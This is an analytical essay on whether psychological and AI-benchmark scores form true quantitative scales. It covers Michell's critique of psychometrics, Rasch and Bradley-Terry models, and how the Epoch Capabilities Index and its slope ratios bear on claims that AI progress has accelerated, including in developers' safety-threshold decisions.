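Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks better statistics would not solve the problem, because it arises before any statistics are applied. His argument has four premises. One is that measurement requires a quantity. Michell (1997) holds that magnitudes are measurable because real numbers can express the ratios between them, and that only an attribute whose levels add as Hölder's axioms describe has such ratios. Another premise is that it is an empirical question whether an ability has this structure, so it might not.

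Michell also claims that psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, assume that mental ability is a quantity without testing that assumption. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008), he argues that Stevens's definition of measurement, which any rule for assigning numerals satisfies, helped them avoid the question. He adds that textbooks on modern test models typically list the assumptions that a single trait is at work, that nothing else links a person's answers, and that the chance of success follows a stated curve. They rarely list the assumption that the trait is a quantity. When a model fits badly, its users question one of the three listed assumptions and don't question whether the trait is a quantity.

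The remaining premise is that order does not imply quantity. Suppose four levels of an attribute have the values 2, 3, 5 and 6. Order alone shows that the ratio of 6 to 2 exceeds the ratio of 5 to 3, because 6 is greater than 5 and 2 is less than 3. But order alone doesn't determine whether the ratio of 6 to 3 exceeds the ratio of 5 to 2. With these values it doesn't (2 against 2.5), but if the top level were 9 instead of 6, it would (3 against 2.5), even though the order of the levels would be the same. Michell calculates that order determines exactly half of all such comparisons, and concludes that order is half of quantity and additive structure is the other half.

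These premises support the conclusion that nobody knows whether psychological tests measure anything, but they don't show that abilities are not quantities. *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (Michell, 2000) makes the harsher charge that psychometrics is a pathological science, because its practitioners accept an untested hypothesis and then ignore that they haven't tested it. Michell would exempt anyone who openly called the hypothesis provisional. He attributes psychologists' silence about the missing tests to their wish for psychology to look like physics and their need for research grants. He may be right, but those motives have no bearing on whether ability is a quantity.

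### Steps that differ in kind

Michell later gave a reason for thinking that abilities really are only ordered. He calls an order heterogeneous if the differences between its levels differ in kind. His example, from Kant, is the series human, primate, mammal, vertebrate, animal. Each concept is more specific than the next, so the series has an order. But what separates humans from other primates is different in kind from what separates primates from other mammals, so the two differences can't be compared in size.

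Michell considers three mathematics questions of increasing difficulty. He thinks the knowledge and strategies someone needs to get from the first to the second differ from those needed to get from the second to the third. If mathematical ability is just this series of states of knowledge, then the two steps are not equal, and neither is larger. No better instrument could compare them, because they have no sizes to compare. He suggests describing what a person can do instead of giving a number, and warns that teaching that helps at one level may not help at another.

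Cristian Larroulet Philippi, a philosopher of science, raises several objections in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (2024). One is that a single attribute can have many causes. One animal may owe its chances of survival to long legs and another to sharp eyesight, but it would be odd to conclude that fitness can't be a quantity. A more damaging objection is that Michell's account undermines even the claim that such attributes are ordered. Michell's example is a scale of elderly people's independence, which lists twelve capacities from climbing stairs to bowel control. He counts one person as more independent than another if they can do everything the other can and something more. But if one person can climb stairs but not bathe, and another can bathe but not climb stairs, then by this rule neither is more independent and they aren't equal either. The same problem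 arises when pupils learn mathematical topics in different orders.

Larroulet Philippi mainly replies that many psychometricians don't identify an ability with the set of things a person can do. They suppose that an underlying ability explains those performances, and this ability could vary in amount even if the performances differ in kind. Michell's argument therefore doesn't refute them. But supposing that such a quantity exists is only the beginning of a research programme, and Larroulet Philippi grants that psychologists lack the detailed quantitative theories that would justify the supposition for most human attributes. I think Michell's opponents still have to show that ability is a quantity, even though he hasn't shown that it can't be.

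### The Rasch model and its defenders

The models that treat ability as an underlying cause belong to item response theory. Their users infer each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers, so ability is latent: nobody observes it directly. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If θ is a person's ability and b is a question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is

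P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. It is 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher, 88 per cent when it is two units higher, and 27 per cent when it is one unit lower. The curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success is the item response function. Its inverse, which turns a chance of success back into the gap, is the link function. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the log-odds of a right answer are just θ − b. Two people one unit apart therefore differ by the same log-odds on every question, whether their chances are 50 and 73 per cent or 27 and 50.

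Borsboom and Mellenbergh, two psychometricians at the University of Amsterdam, rely on item response models in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004). They concede that Michell's criticism applies to classical test theory, the older approach behind much everyday testing. That theory defines a person's true score as the average over endless imaginary repetitions of the test, so it fits any test and no result could refute it. Item response models often fail to fit, and researchers reject them when they do. But a failure counts against all of a model's assumptions together, including the single trait and the shape of the curve, so it doesn't test the assumption of quantity alone. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, so this is no sign of pathology.

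Michell replied that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), he argues that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. He also doubts that a good fit shows much, because test makers usually discard questions that fit badly, and he says they could make a test fit almost any model by discarding enough of them. This is a strong objection to citing a finished test's fit as evidence that ability is a quantity, but it is weaker when researchers fix the questions in advance.

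Michell's most interesting objection is that the distances in the Rasch model come from people's errors. If better testing conditions removed every slip and lucky guess, each person would pass every question up to a certain difficulty and fail every harder one. Such results, known as a Guttman scale, put people and questions in order but don't show how far apart they are. More precise observation would therefore destroy the distances. Michell compares this to an astronomer who can see planets around a star only while haze obscures the view.

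The comparison works if the variation in people's answers is only measurement error, but some of it may belong to the ability itself. A person who solves a certain kind of problem three times in four is better at it than a person who solves it half the time, and a quieter examination room wouldn't make either of them infallible. In that case the model's distances describe real differences in how reliably people succeed, though this doesn't settle whether they also describe how much ability people have.

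### Whether conjoint measurement can settle it

Additive conjoint measurement seems well suited to this dispute because it can establish an interval scale from the order of results alone. The Rasch model has the required additive form, since it treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of a person's ability and a question's ease. In 1979, Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer argued that the model is a probabilistic special case of conjoint measurement, and they compared the two methods on two data sets. Borsboom and Mellenbergh cite their work against Michell, who had attacked the Rasch model while recommending conjoint measurement.

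Andrew Kyngdon objected that conjoint measurement maps observed relations among things onto numbers, whereas the Rasch model's orderly relations hold between probabilities, which nobody observes. In *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), Borsboom and Zand Scholten agree that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint measurement, but maintain that it could in principle. Both sides can be right. If the true probabilities follow the Rasch formula exactly, they satisfy every cancellation condition. But software that fits the model will print an ability for each person even when the conditions fail, so the printed numbers are no evidence that they hold.

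The evidence has to come from the conditions themselves, and Michell shows that only some comparisons bear on them. Even if ability is merely ordered, an abler person will do better on an easy question than a weaker person does on a hard one. It is more informative to compare the abler person's chance on the harder question with the weaker person's chance on the easier one, because the result shows whether the difference in ability outweighs the difference in difficulty.

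Sampling error makes such comparisons hard to use. If 100 people in each of two ability groups answer a question, and about half of each group get it right, the difference between the groups' success rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a true difference of 4 points could easily appear reversed. George Karabatsos and Benjamin Domingue have developed statistical versions of the cancellation tests that check whether the observed rates depart from the axioms by more than chance would explain.

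Very large samples bring the opposite problem. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, so even small departures from the axioms become visible. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a commentary on Michell's work, argues that any real test would then fail, since no behaviour depends on exactly one trait. If so, the size of the departures matters more than whether a test passes, since a scale can fail and still be close enough to interval for the comparison somebody wants to make.

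Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that test results that violate the axioms wouldn't show that an ability isn't a quantity. A clever candidate may miss an easy question by reading too much into it, so one question can be harder than another for able candidates but easier for everyone else. That pattern violates the axioms, even though the answers may still depend on a quantity of intelligence. But if an ability could be a quantity whatever the tests show, the tests don't support the claim that it is one either.

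Günter Trendler rejects conjoint measurement. According to the abstract of his *Conjoint measurement undone*, reproduced in Gelman's *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019), researchers can't determine levels of the quantities it is meant to measure without already having other quantities tied to them. The method therefore has no advantage over the indirect methods of physics and is "practically useless". In the case of ability, an experimenter who wants to match people of equal ability has only their answers to go by.

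Michell, the critic of psychometrics, defended conjoint measurement against Trendler's criticism. *Conjoint measurement underdone* (Michell, 2019) distinguishes equal steps that researchers construct from the equal steps that a quantity contains whether or not anyone constructs them. The theory presupposes only the second kind, so psychologists can still use it to test whether an attribute is quantitative. An earlier reply, *The cat came back* (Markus and Borsboom, 2012), similarly argues that Trendler confuses what must be true with what one must know.

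David Krantz, who co-wrote *Foundations of Measurement*, and Thomas Wallsten also replied. They admitted that psychologists had used conjoint measurement far less than they once hoped, but thought the hope had been unrealistic, since people measured lengths and weights successfully long before anyone wrote down axioms. In their view, the axioms mainly help expose hidden assumptions. They rejected Trendler's claim that psychology has no interval scales, citing research on loudness, consumer preferences and judgements under uncertainty. These are useful counterexamples to the general claim that psychology can't have such scales, but none of them is a scale of mental ability.

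### Many scales for the same answers

Even an item response model that fits perfectly leaves a choice of scale. In 1975 Frederic Lord, who wrote the football parable, pointed out that one can stretch or squeeze the model's ability scale in any way that preserves order. The model still predicts the same answers as long as one redraws its curves to match. For example, Michell rewrites the Rasch model by replacing each ability and difficulty with e raised to that power. The chance of success then depends on the ratio of ability to difficulty instead of the difference. Three people with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 now have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the gaps between them, which were equal, become 1.7 and 4.7. No set of answers could be evidence for one version over the other.

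The cancellation tests would narrow this choice if a set of questions passed them, but adding ability and ease instead of multiplying them would still be a convention. So it is meaningful to say that two Rasch gaps are equal in log-odds of success. They are equal in amounts of ability only if we also assume that log-odds are the right unit for ability.

Many uses of test scores don't depend on whether mental ability is a quantity. A university that admits its hundred best candidates only needs to rank them, and Michell accepts that most practical decisions based on test scores need only a ranking. Feuerstahler (2023), in *Scale Type Revisited*, goes further and denies that scale type is essential for developing psychological and educational measures. Scale type becomes essential when someone compares gains or gaps at different points on the scale.

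Research on schooling routinely compares gaps between test scores. Suppose typical children in two groups score 30 and 20 when they start school, and 70 and 55 three years later. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15. On a logarithmic scale it has shrunk, because the higher score was 1.5 times the lower at the start and is only 1.27 times the lower at the end. Both scales rank the children in the same order, but the choice between them determines whether schools appear to widen inequality or reduce it.

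The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2013 that this can happen with real data. They studied the gap in reading scores between black and white American children from kindergarten to third grade, using two national surveys, and rescaled the scores without changing their order. Rescalings that they judged plausible reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. They concluded that all of the apparent growth up to first grade, and some of the growth after it, probably came from how the scores were scaled.

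Growth curves for individual pupils have the same weakness. To put third graders and sixth graders on one scale, test makers have to link tests with different questions, which they can do in several ways. In 2009, Derek Briggs and Jonathan Weeks compared some of these ways using statewide reading results from Colorado. They followed two cohorts from 2003 to 2006, one from grade 3 to grade 6 and the other from grade 4 to grade 7. By varying the statistical model, the method of linking and the method of estimating ability, they built eight scales from the same answers, and the amount of growth depended on the scale. A finding that children learn less each year as they get older may therefore result as much from the choice of scale as from how children learn.

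If one group leads another across the whole range of test scores, it has the higher average on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, so not every comparison is arbitrary. In 2015 Eric Nielsen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, asked how far the true scale would have to depart from the reported one to overturn a finding. He found that only severe distortions would reverse gaps between groups at a single time, but that changes in those gaps over time were much less robust. Checking findings this way is a better guide than a blanket rule for or against averaging, but it requires a judgement about which distortions are severe, and that can't be determined from the test answers.

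### Anchoring scores to adult outcomes

Some economists replace the disputed units of test scores with the units of something that matters later in life. Flavio Cunha and James Heckman, for instance, anchored children's test scores to adult outcomes such as earnings. If children who score 20, 30 and 40 on a test go on to complete an average of 11, 12 and 15 years of schooling, the step from 30 to 40 counts as three times as large as the step from 20 to 30. This ratio stays the same under any order-preserving change to the original scores, because each child keeps the same expected years of schooling.

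In a 2018 paper, Bond and Lang applied this method to the black-white gap in test scores, expressing each score as the average education eventually reached by children with that score. At first the gap still appeared to grow quickly in the early grades. But tests of young children are noisy, so high and low scorers differ less in their eventual education than children of high and low ability do, which makes the early gap look too small. After they corrected for this, the gap was large from the start and roughly constant.

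An anchored scale has real units, but they are units of the outcome. Years of schooling depend on family income and how schools treat children as well as on ability, and the relation between ability and schooling can change from one generation to the next. The choice of outcome also affects which differences in score count as equal. If the children who scored 20, 30 and 40 went on to earn an average of $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 a year, the two 10-point steps that differed threefold in schooling would be equal in earnings. Researchers can do arithmetic with either scale, as long as they say which outcome they are using.

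## Latent ability scales for AI models

Evaluators of AI models now infer one hidden ability from many test results, as psychologists have long done with people, and publish the scores for hundreds of models. This kind of scoring works best in games such as chess, where being good mostly means winning.

### Odds of winning

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, gives each player a positive number s, called strength. When A plays B, the odds that A wins are s_A to s_B, so

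P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A player of strength 6 beats a player of strength 2 three times in four, which is odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying both strengths by ten gives 60 to 20, which is still 3 to 1. Adding 2 to each strength changes the odds to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and squaring each strength changes them to 9 to 1. Only multiplying all strengths by a constant keeps every prediction the same, so strengths form a ratio scale of winning odds. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles that player's odds against every opponent.

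Results can contradict this model. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the model requires A to beat C at 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. No set of strengths can fit players who beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, are logarithms of these strengths. A player's rating is 400 times the base-ten logarithm of s, plus a constant, which turns the formula into

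P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In chess, a lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64 per cent of the time at any level of play, counting a draw as half a win, and doubling the odds always takes about 120 points. The constant added to every rating and the scale factor of 400 are conventions, so Elo points form an interval scale. A player rated 2,400 has twice the rating of one rated 1,200 and should win at odds of 1,000 to 1. A player rated 3,600 also has twice the rating of one rated 1,800, but the odds are about 32,000 to 1.

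The odds of one player beating another depend on the length of the match as well as on skill, so twice the odds doesn't mean twice the skill. If a player wins 60 per cent of single games against an opponent (odds of 1.5 to 1), they win 65 per cent of best-of-three matches (1.8 to 1) and 73 per cent of best-of-nine matches (2.75 to 1). Neither player's skill has changed, but the better player wins longer matches more reliably. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of chess engines that never lose to a human. Their odds are unlimited, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess, since much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

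Some AI leaderboards use the same model. They show people two systems' answers to a prompt and count the preferred answer as a win. Twice the odds then refers to the odds that similar voters, given similar prompts, will prefer one system's answer.

A benchmark can also serve as the opponent. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that answers a third correctly has odds of 1 to 2, so the first has twice the strength of the second. As Lewis points out, this is nearly the Rasch model, whose ability scale is the logarithm of such strengths. These strengths form a ratio scale for the odds of answering those questions correctly, not for mathematical ability.

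### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known latent scale for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. No single benchmark covers several years of progress, because early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and recent models score close to 100 per cent on easy ones. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the scores of models tested on more than one of them to work out how difficult each benchmark is.

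Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. For a model m and a benchmark b, they assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ is the logistic curve of the Rasch model, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope α_b, which the Rasch model lacks, sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent if α_b is 1 and 88 per cent if α_b is 2. A benchmark with a high α_b therefore distinguishes well between models of similar capability, but only over a narrow range.

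Software then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not include release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The scores can't determine every number in the formula. Ho and colleagues note that the scale can still be shifted or rescaled without changing the predicted scores. For example, a model with C = 3 on a benchmark with D = 1 and α = 1 has a predicted score of σ(2), or 88 per cent. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty gives 13 − 11 = 2, so the predicted score is the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves it the same, since 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. Shifting and rescaling are the permissible transformations of an interval scale, so C has an interval scale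 if the logistic curve is right.

The ratio between two models' scores on Epoch AI's scale changes with the choice of zero and unit. In the original paper, the benchmark WinoGrande had a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, a ratio of 1.46. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a ratio of 1.15.

The model also assumes that one number can describe a system's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The index predicts most scores fairly well, but Claude models do better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark with images. Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern. So the order of two models from different companies can depend on the mix of benchmarks. The weighting also depends partly on how questions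 are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves would roughly double the influence of its questions.

### What the curve decides

The intervals on this scale come from the logistic curve. If three models score 27, 50 and 88 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve puts them at −1, 0 and 2 relative to the benchmark's difficulty, so the step from the middle model to the best is twice the step from the weakest to the middle. Other curves that rise from 0 to 100 per cent, whether smoothly or in a straight line, give different steps.

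| Curve | Step from 27% to 50% | Step from 50% to 88% | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Normal (from the bell curve) | 0.61 | 1.18 | 1.9 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0 and 100% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Lopsided, levelling off slowly near 0% | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Lopsided, levelling off slowly near 100% | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

(The lopsided curves are 1 − e^(−e^x) and e^(−e^(−x)).) The ratio in the last column doesn't depend on the arbitrary units in each row, yet it ranges from 1.4 to 2.7 for the same three scores.

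The choice between a logistic curve and a straight line matters most near 0 and 100 per cent. Going from 95 to 99 per cent is as large a gain as going from 50 to 84 on the logistic curve, but less than an eighth as large on the straight line.

Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess ratings originally assumed the normal curve, and Lewis explains that the logistic curve replaced it because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. Chess federations can count upsets across an enormous number of games, but AI evaluators have far less data, and errors in the answer keys distort scores at the top, where the curves differ most. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs instead of the logistic curve, and it fitted the scores about equally well. Lewis reports that it explained 86.8 per cent of the variation, compared with 86.4 per cent for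 the logistic curve.

Epoch AI nevertheless describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a jump from 140 to 150. It says the slope of a trend means nothing on its own, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. It also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

Part of this claim follows from the formula, because on any one benchmark a 10-point gain adds the same amount to the log-odds of success wherever the gain starts. But the formula contains nothing about what impresses people. Lewis recalls that in the original paper, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came out at possibly twice the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made progress feel gradual, or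 that they had too little data on the older models. Either may be true. But if nobody counts a clash with people's impressions against the scale, the claim that equal gains are equally impressive hasn't been tested.

### Has progress doubled in speed?

"Progress has doubled in speed" is a meaningful claim on an interval scale, and several analyses of the ECI have reached roughly this conclusion.

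Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the capability of frontier models, meaning those that were the best yet at release. The breakpoint, estimated from the data, was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. On the present ECI scale, those slopes would be about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, and their ratio would still be 1.95.

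They also tested the method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a true doubling within two or three months. But when the simulated progress was perfectly steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. So a ratio of 1.95 from this method is weak evidence on its own, and it also fell just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration.

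Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better procedure. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record and checked how well each predicted the later part, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. Two straight lines predicted the ECI best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards smoothly also did well, so the record doesn't show whether progress sped up once or kept accelerating.

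In an update with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 frontier reasoning models and another to 10 frontier non-reasoning models. The lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The highest score in the series was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

This acceleration is a fact about the models only if equal intervals on the scale represent equal differences in ability. If each point above 137, roughly where reasoning models begin, were relabelled as 0.45 of a point, the models would keep their order, but the frontier would rise at about 6 points a year throughout. Epoch's evidence against this relabelling is the logistic curve and the benchmarks that link the older models to the newer ones.

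### A slope ratio in a safety decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used such a ratio in deciding how dangerous a new model is. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold is met if a model can replace the company's researchers, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that probably comes from automation. Anthropic uses a doubling as its working figure for such an acceleration.

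Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI in April 2026, in section 2.3.6 of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a model). This version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic plotted its own frontier models' scores over time, split the trend at a breakpoint, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

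This arithmetic suits an interval scale, but the result is very imprecise. The range includes values on both sides of 2, and hardly any models come after the latest breakpoint. The newest model's position was also the least certain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have favoured the model's strengths more or less.

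Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards and argued that AI had not caused the bend. It gave four reasons:

- Interviews with the staff involved traced the gains to human research, done without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least support in public.
- Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview had come from earlier models, so the slope couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.
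- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries shrank when staff looked into them.

The company concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold. It relied mainly on its staff's daily experience that the model couldn't replace senior researchers, so the slope ratio was only one input to the decision. Three of the four reasons concern the cause of the acceleration, which even a perfectly measured ratio of 4 wouldn't have shown.

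The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 used the same index for a different argument. The new model scored 161.3, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had begun to speed up its own development, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was. It was about the same distance above the line, which suggests a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Like the slope ratio, this argument requires the index to have equal intervals. The 95 per cent intervals for the two models' scores, 157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8, also mostly overlap, so the results are consistent with a return to the old rate or with considerable further acceleration.

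Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, didn't cross the threshold either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends.

### Faster models or sharper benchmarks

Lewis argues that the apparent acceleration of 2024 could come from the benchmarks. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. The index has a slope for each benchmark, which is meant to correct for this difference. But Lewis points out that the slopes can be estimated correctly only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted and stretched.

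An invented case shows how the two explanations can be confused. Take six models in order of release, an old benchmark that suits the first three, and a new benchmark that suits the last three. In one version of events, ability rises steadily and the new benchmark is twice as sharp as the old one. In the other, ability starts to rise twice as fast after the third model and the two benchmarks are equally sharp. The logistic formula gives these scores:

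| | Steady progress, sharper new benchmark | Doubled speed, equally sharp benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of the six models | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Old benchmark (%) | 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 | 27, 50, 73, 95, 99.3, 99.9 |
| New benchmark (%) | 0.03, 0.2, 1.8, 12, 50, 88 | 0.2, 0.7, 1.8, 12, 50, 88 |

The two columns are identical for the models that each benchmark was built to test. They differ only in how new models do on the old benchmark and how the weakest models do on the new one. Evaluators seldom run those tests, and a few lucky guesses or errors in the answer key could hide the difference. A benchmark of intermediate difficulty would help, because it would give informative scores for both the last of the old models and the first of the new. The ECI has many benchmarks that link models in this way, but an error in one link carries over to everything above it,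 as it does when test makers link school tests from one grade to the next.

Lewis looked for signs of this in Epoch's data and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as sharp as earlier ones. The figure rises to about 2, roughly the size of the apparent acceleration, without a statistical adjustment that pulls the slopes towards zero. He rightly calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the benchmarks really had become sharper and the index had corrected for it. The older benchmarks might also look less sharp only because most of the models tested on them score near the top.

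He also worries that adding newer benchmarks tilts the index towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which many of them test and which reasoning models do best. If so, progress on the index did speed up, but partly because the index had come to measure a different mix of skills.

Lewis doesn't think that changing the curve for all benchmarks at once would alter the broad picture. He notes that a model's ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with its plain rank, so the chart looks much the same when models are plotted by rank alone. This supports the general upward trend but not a claim that progress is accelerating, because even a straight line and a line that doubles its slope halfway along have a correlation of almost 0.99.

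When Lewis wrote, Epoch AI had already compared the ECI with three other measures. An index built from individual mathematics questions and the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) both showed the same acceleration as the ECI. The third measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't concentrated on. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch warns that the ECI and the two measures that matched it mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models directly.

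These checks make it unlikely that the acceleration is a quirk of the particular benchmarks in the ECI. They are weaker evidence against Lewis's explanation, because the two measures that agree with the ECI were also built by joining different sets of tasks. He estimates that the only part of the mathematics index from before 2024 is 30 to 40 per cent less sharp than the newer parts. METR's measure joins a set of short tasks to a set of longer ones, which he thinks is sharper. WeirdML, the measure that shows no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so it has no join where a false change of pace could appear. Its result is consistent with both Lewis's explanation and Epoch's.

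A more direct test would be to run the newest models on old benchmarks and old models on new ones, after correcting the answer keys. One could also recompute the index from older or newer benchmarks alone. Lewis didn't try this because he expected the remaining data to be too sparse to show even a real change of pace. For now, it seems likely that progress on mathematics and coding benchmarks sped up in 2024. Whether the pace doubled is much less certain, because that depends on the scale's intervals as well as the direction of the change.

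### Model size and measurement error

A rise in a latent score can come from a larger training run, from better methods, or from luck in the testing. Ho and colleagues separate the contribution of computing power from the contribution of better methods with the formula

C = k log F + b

where F is the amount of computation used in training, k is the gain in capability for each unit of log F, and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training recipe. They then worked out b for the other models and watched it rise. At fixed computing power, better methods alone added about 0.3 units of capability a year, when the frontier as a whole was rising by about 0.55.

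This division into shares is valid on an interval scale but very rough. The value of k was 0.18 and 0.20 for the first two Llama families and 0.12 for the third, and better methods could plausibly contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

They found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, although they had put no information about computing power into the index. One might hope that such a regular relation would show C to be the natural scale, as physical laws eventually did for temperature. But the same relation can be written as

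e^C = e^b × F^k

which is just as simple a law for a different scale. On that scale, each equal step in C becomes a multiplication, and steady progress becomes exponential. The relation with computing power gives no reason to prefer one version to the other.

Measurement error is easier to deal with than the choice of scale. Epoch recalculates its index 500 times from resampled data to see how much the scores move, and Anthropic similarly refits its own index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for recent frontier models extend about 3 points either way. GPT-5 Pro counts as a frontier model because it scored 150.3 when GPT-5 had 150.0, but that lead is far too small to be sure of.

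Picking record-holders also favours models with lucky scores. If two equally good models had independent errors of this size, the higher score would be about 1 point too high on average, and with ten such models the highest would be nearly 3 points too high. Having more competing models could therefore raise the frontier by perhaps 2 points without any progress. That is small compared with the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, but close to the whole difference between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5.

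## Averaging, multiplying and ranking benchmark scores

Most comparisons of AI models use the percentage of tasks that each model passes on a benchmark, and often an average of several such percentages. These numbers are simpler than a latent ability such as the ECI, and computing them doesn't require assuming a curve. Arithmetic on a percentage is sound as long as it concerns only tasks passed. As measures of how much ability a model has, though, the percentages depend on which tasks the benchmark's designers picked, and the averages also depend on how someone combined the percentages.

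### What the designers of a benchmark decide

Suppose 60 of the 300 problems in a mathematics benchmark require the same technique. A model that learns the technique gains 20 percentage points. If only three of the problems required it, the same improvement would add one point. So a sudden rise in score can mean that a model got much better at mathematics, or that it learned a single technique that many of the problems require.

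Faulty questions can also affect rankings. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that about 8.8 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, have defects, such as grading that accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". Without those questions, DeepSeek-R1's score rises from 80.9 to 94.6 per cent, and it moves from ninth to second among eleven models. Removing questions can't explain the whole rise, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed question, its score would have reached only 88.7 per cent, enough for seventh place. Something else, perhaps the grading, must also have changed.

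An average over several benchmarks also involves weights, even when nobody chooses them. Say system A passes 9 of 10 tasks on one benchmark and 50 of 100 on another, while system B passes 5 of 10 and 60 of 100. A has the higher average percentage, 70 to 55, but B passed more tasks, 65 to 59. Averaging the percentages makes each task on the short benchmark count ten times as much as a task on the long one.

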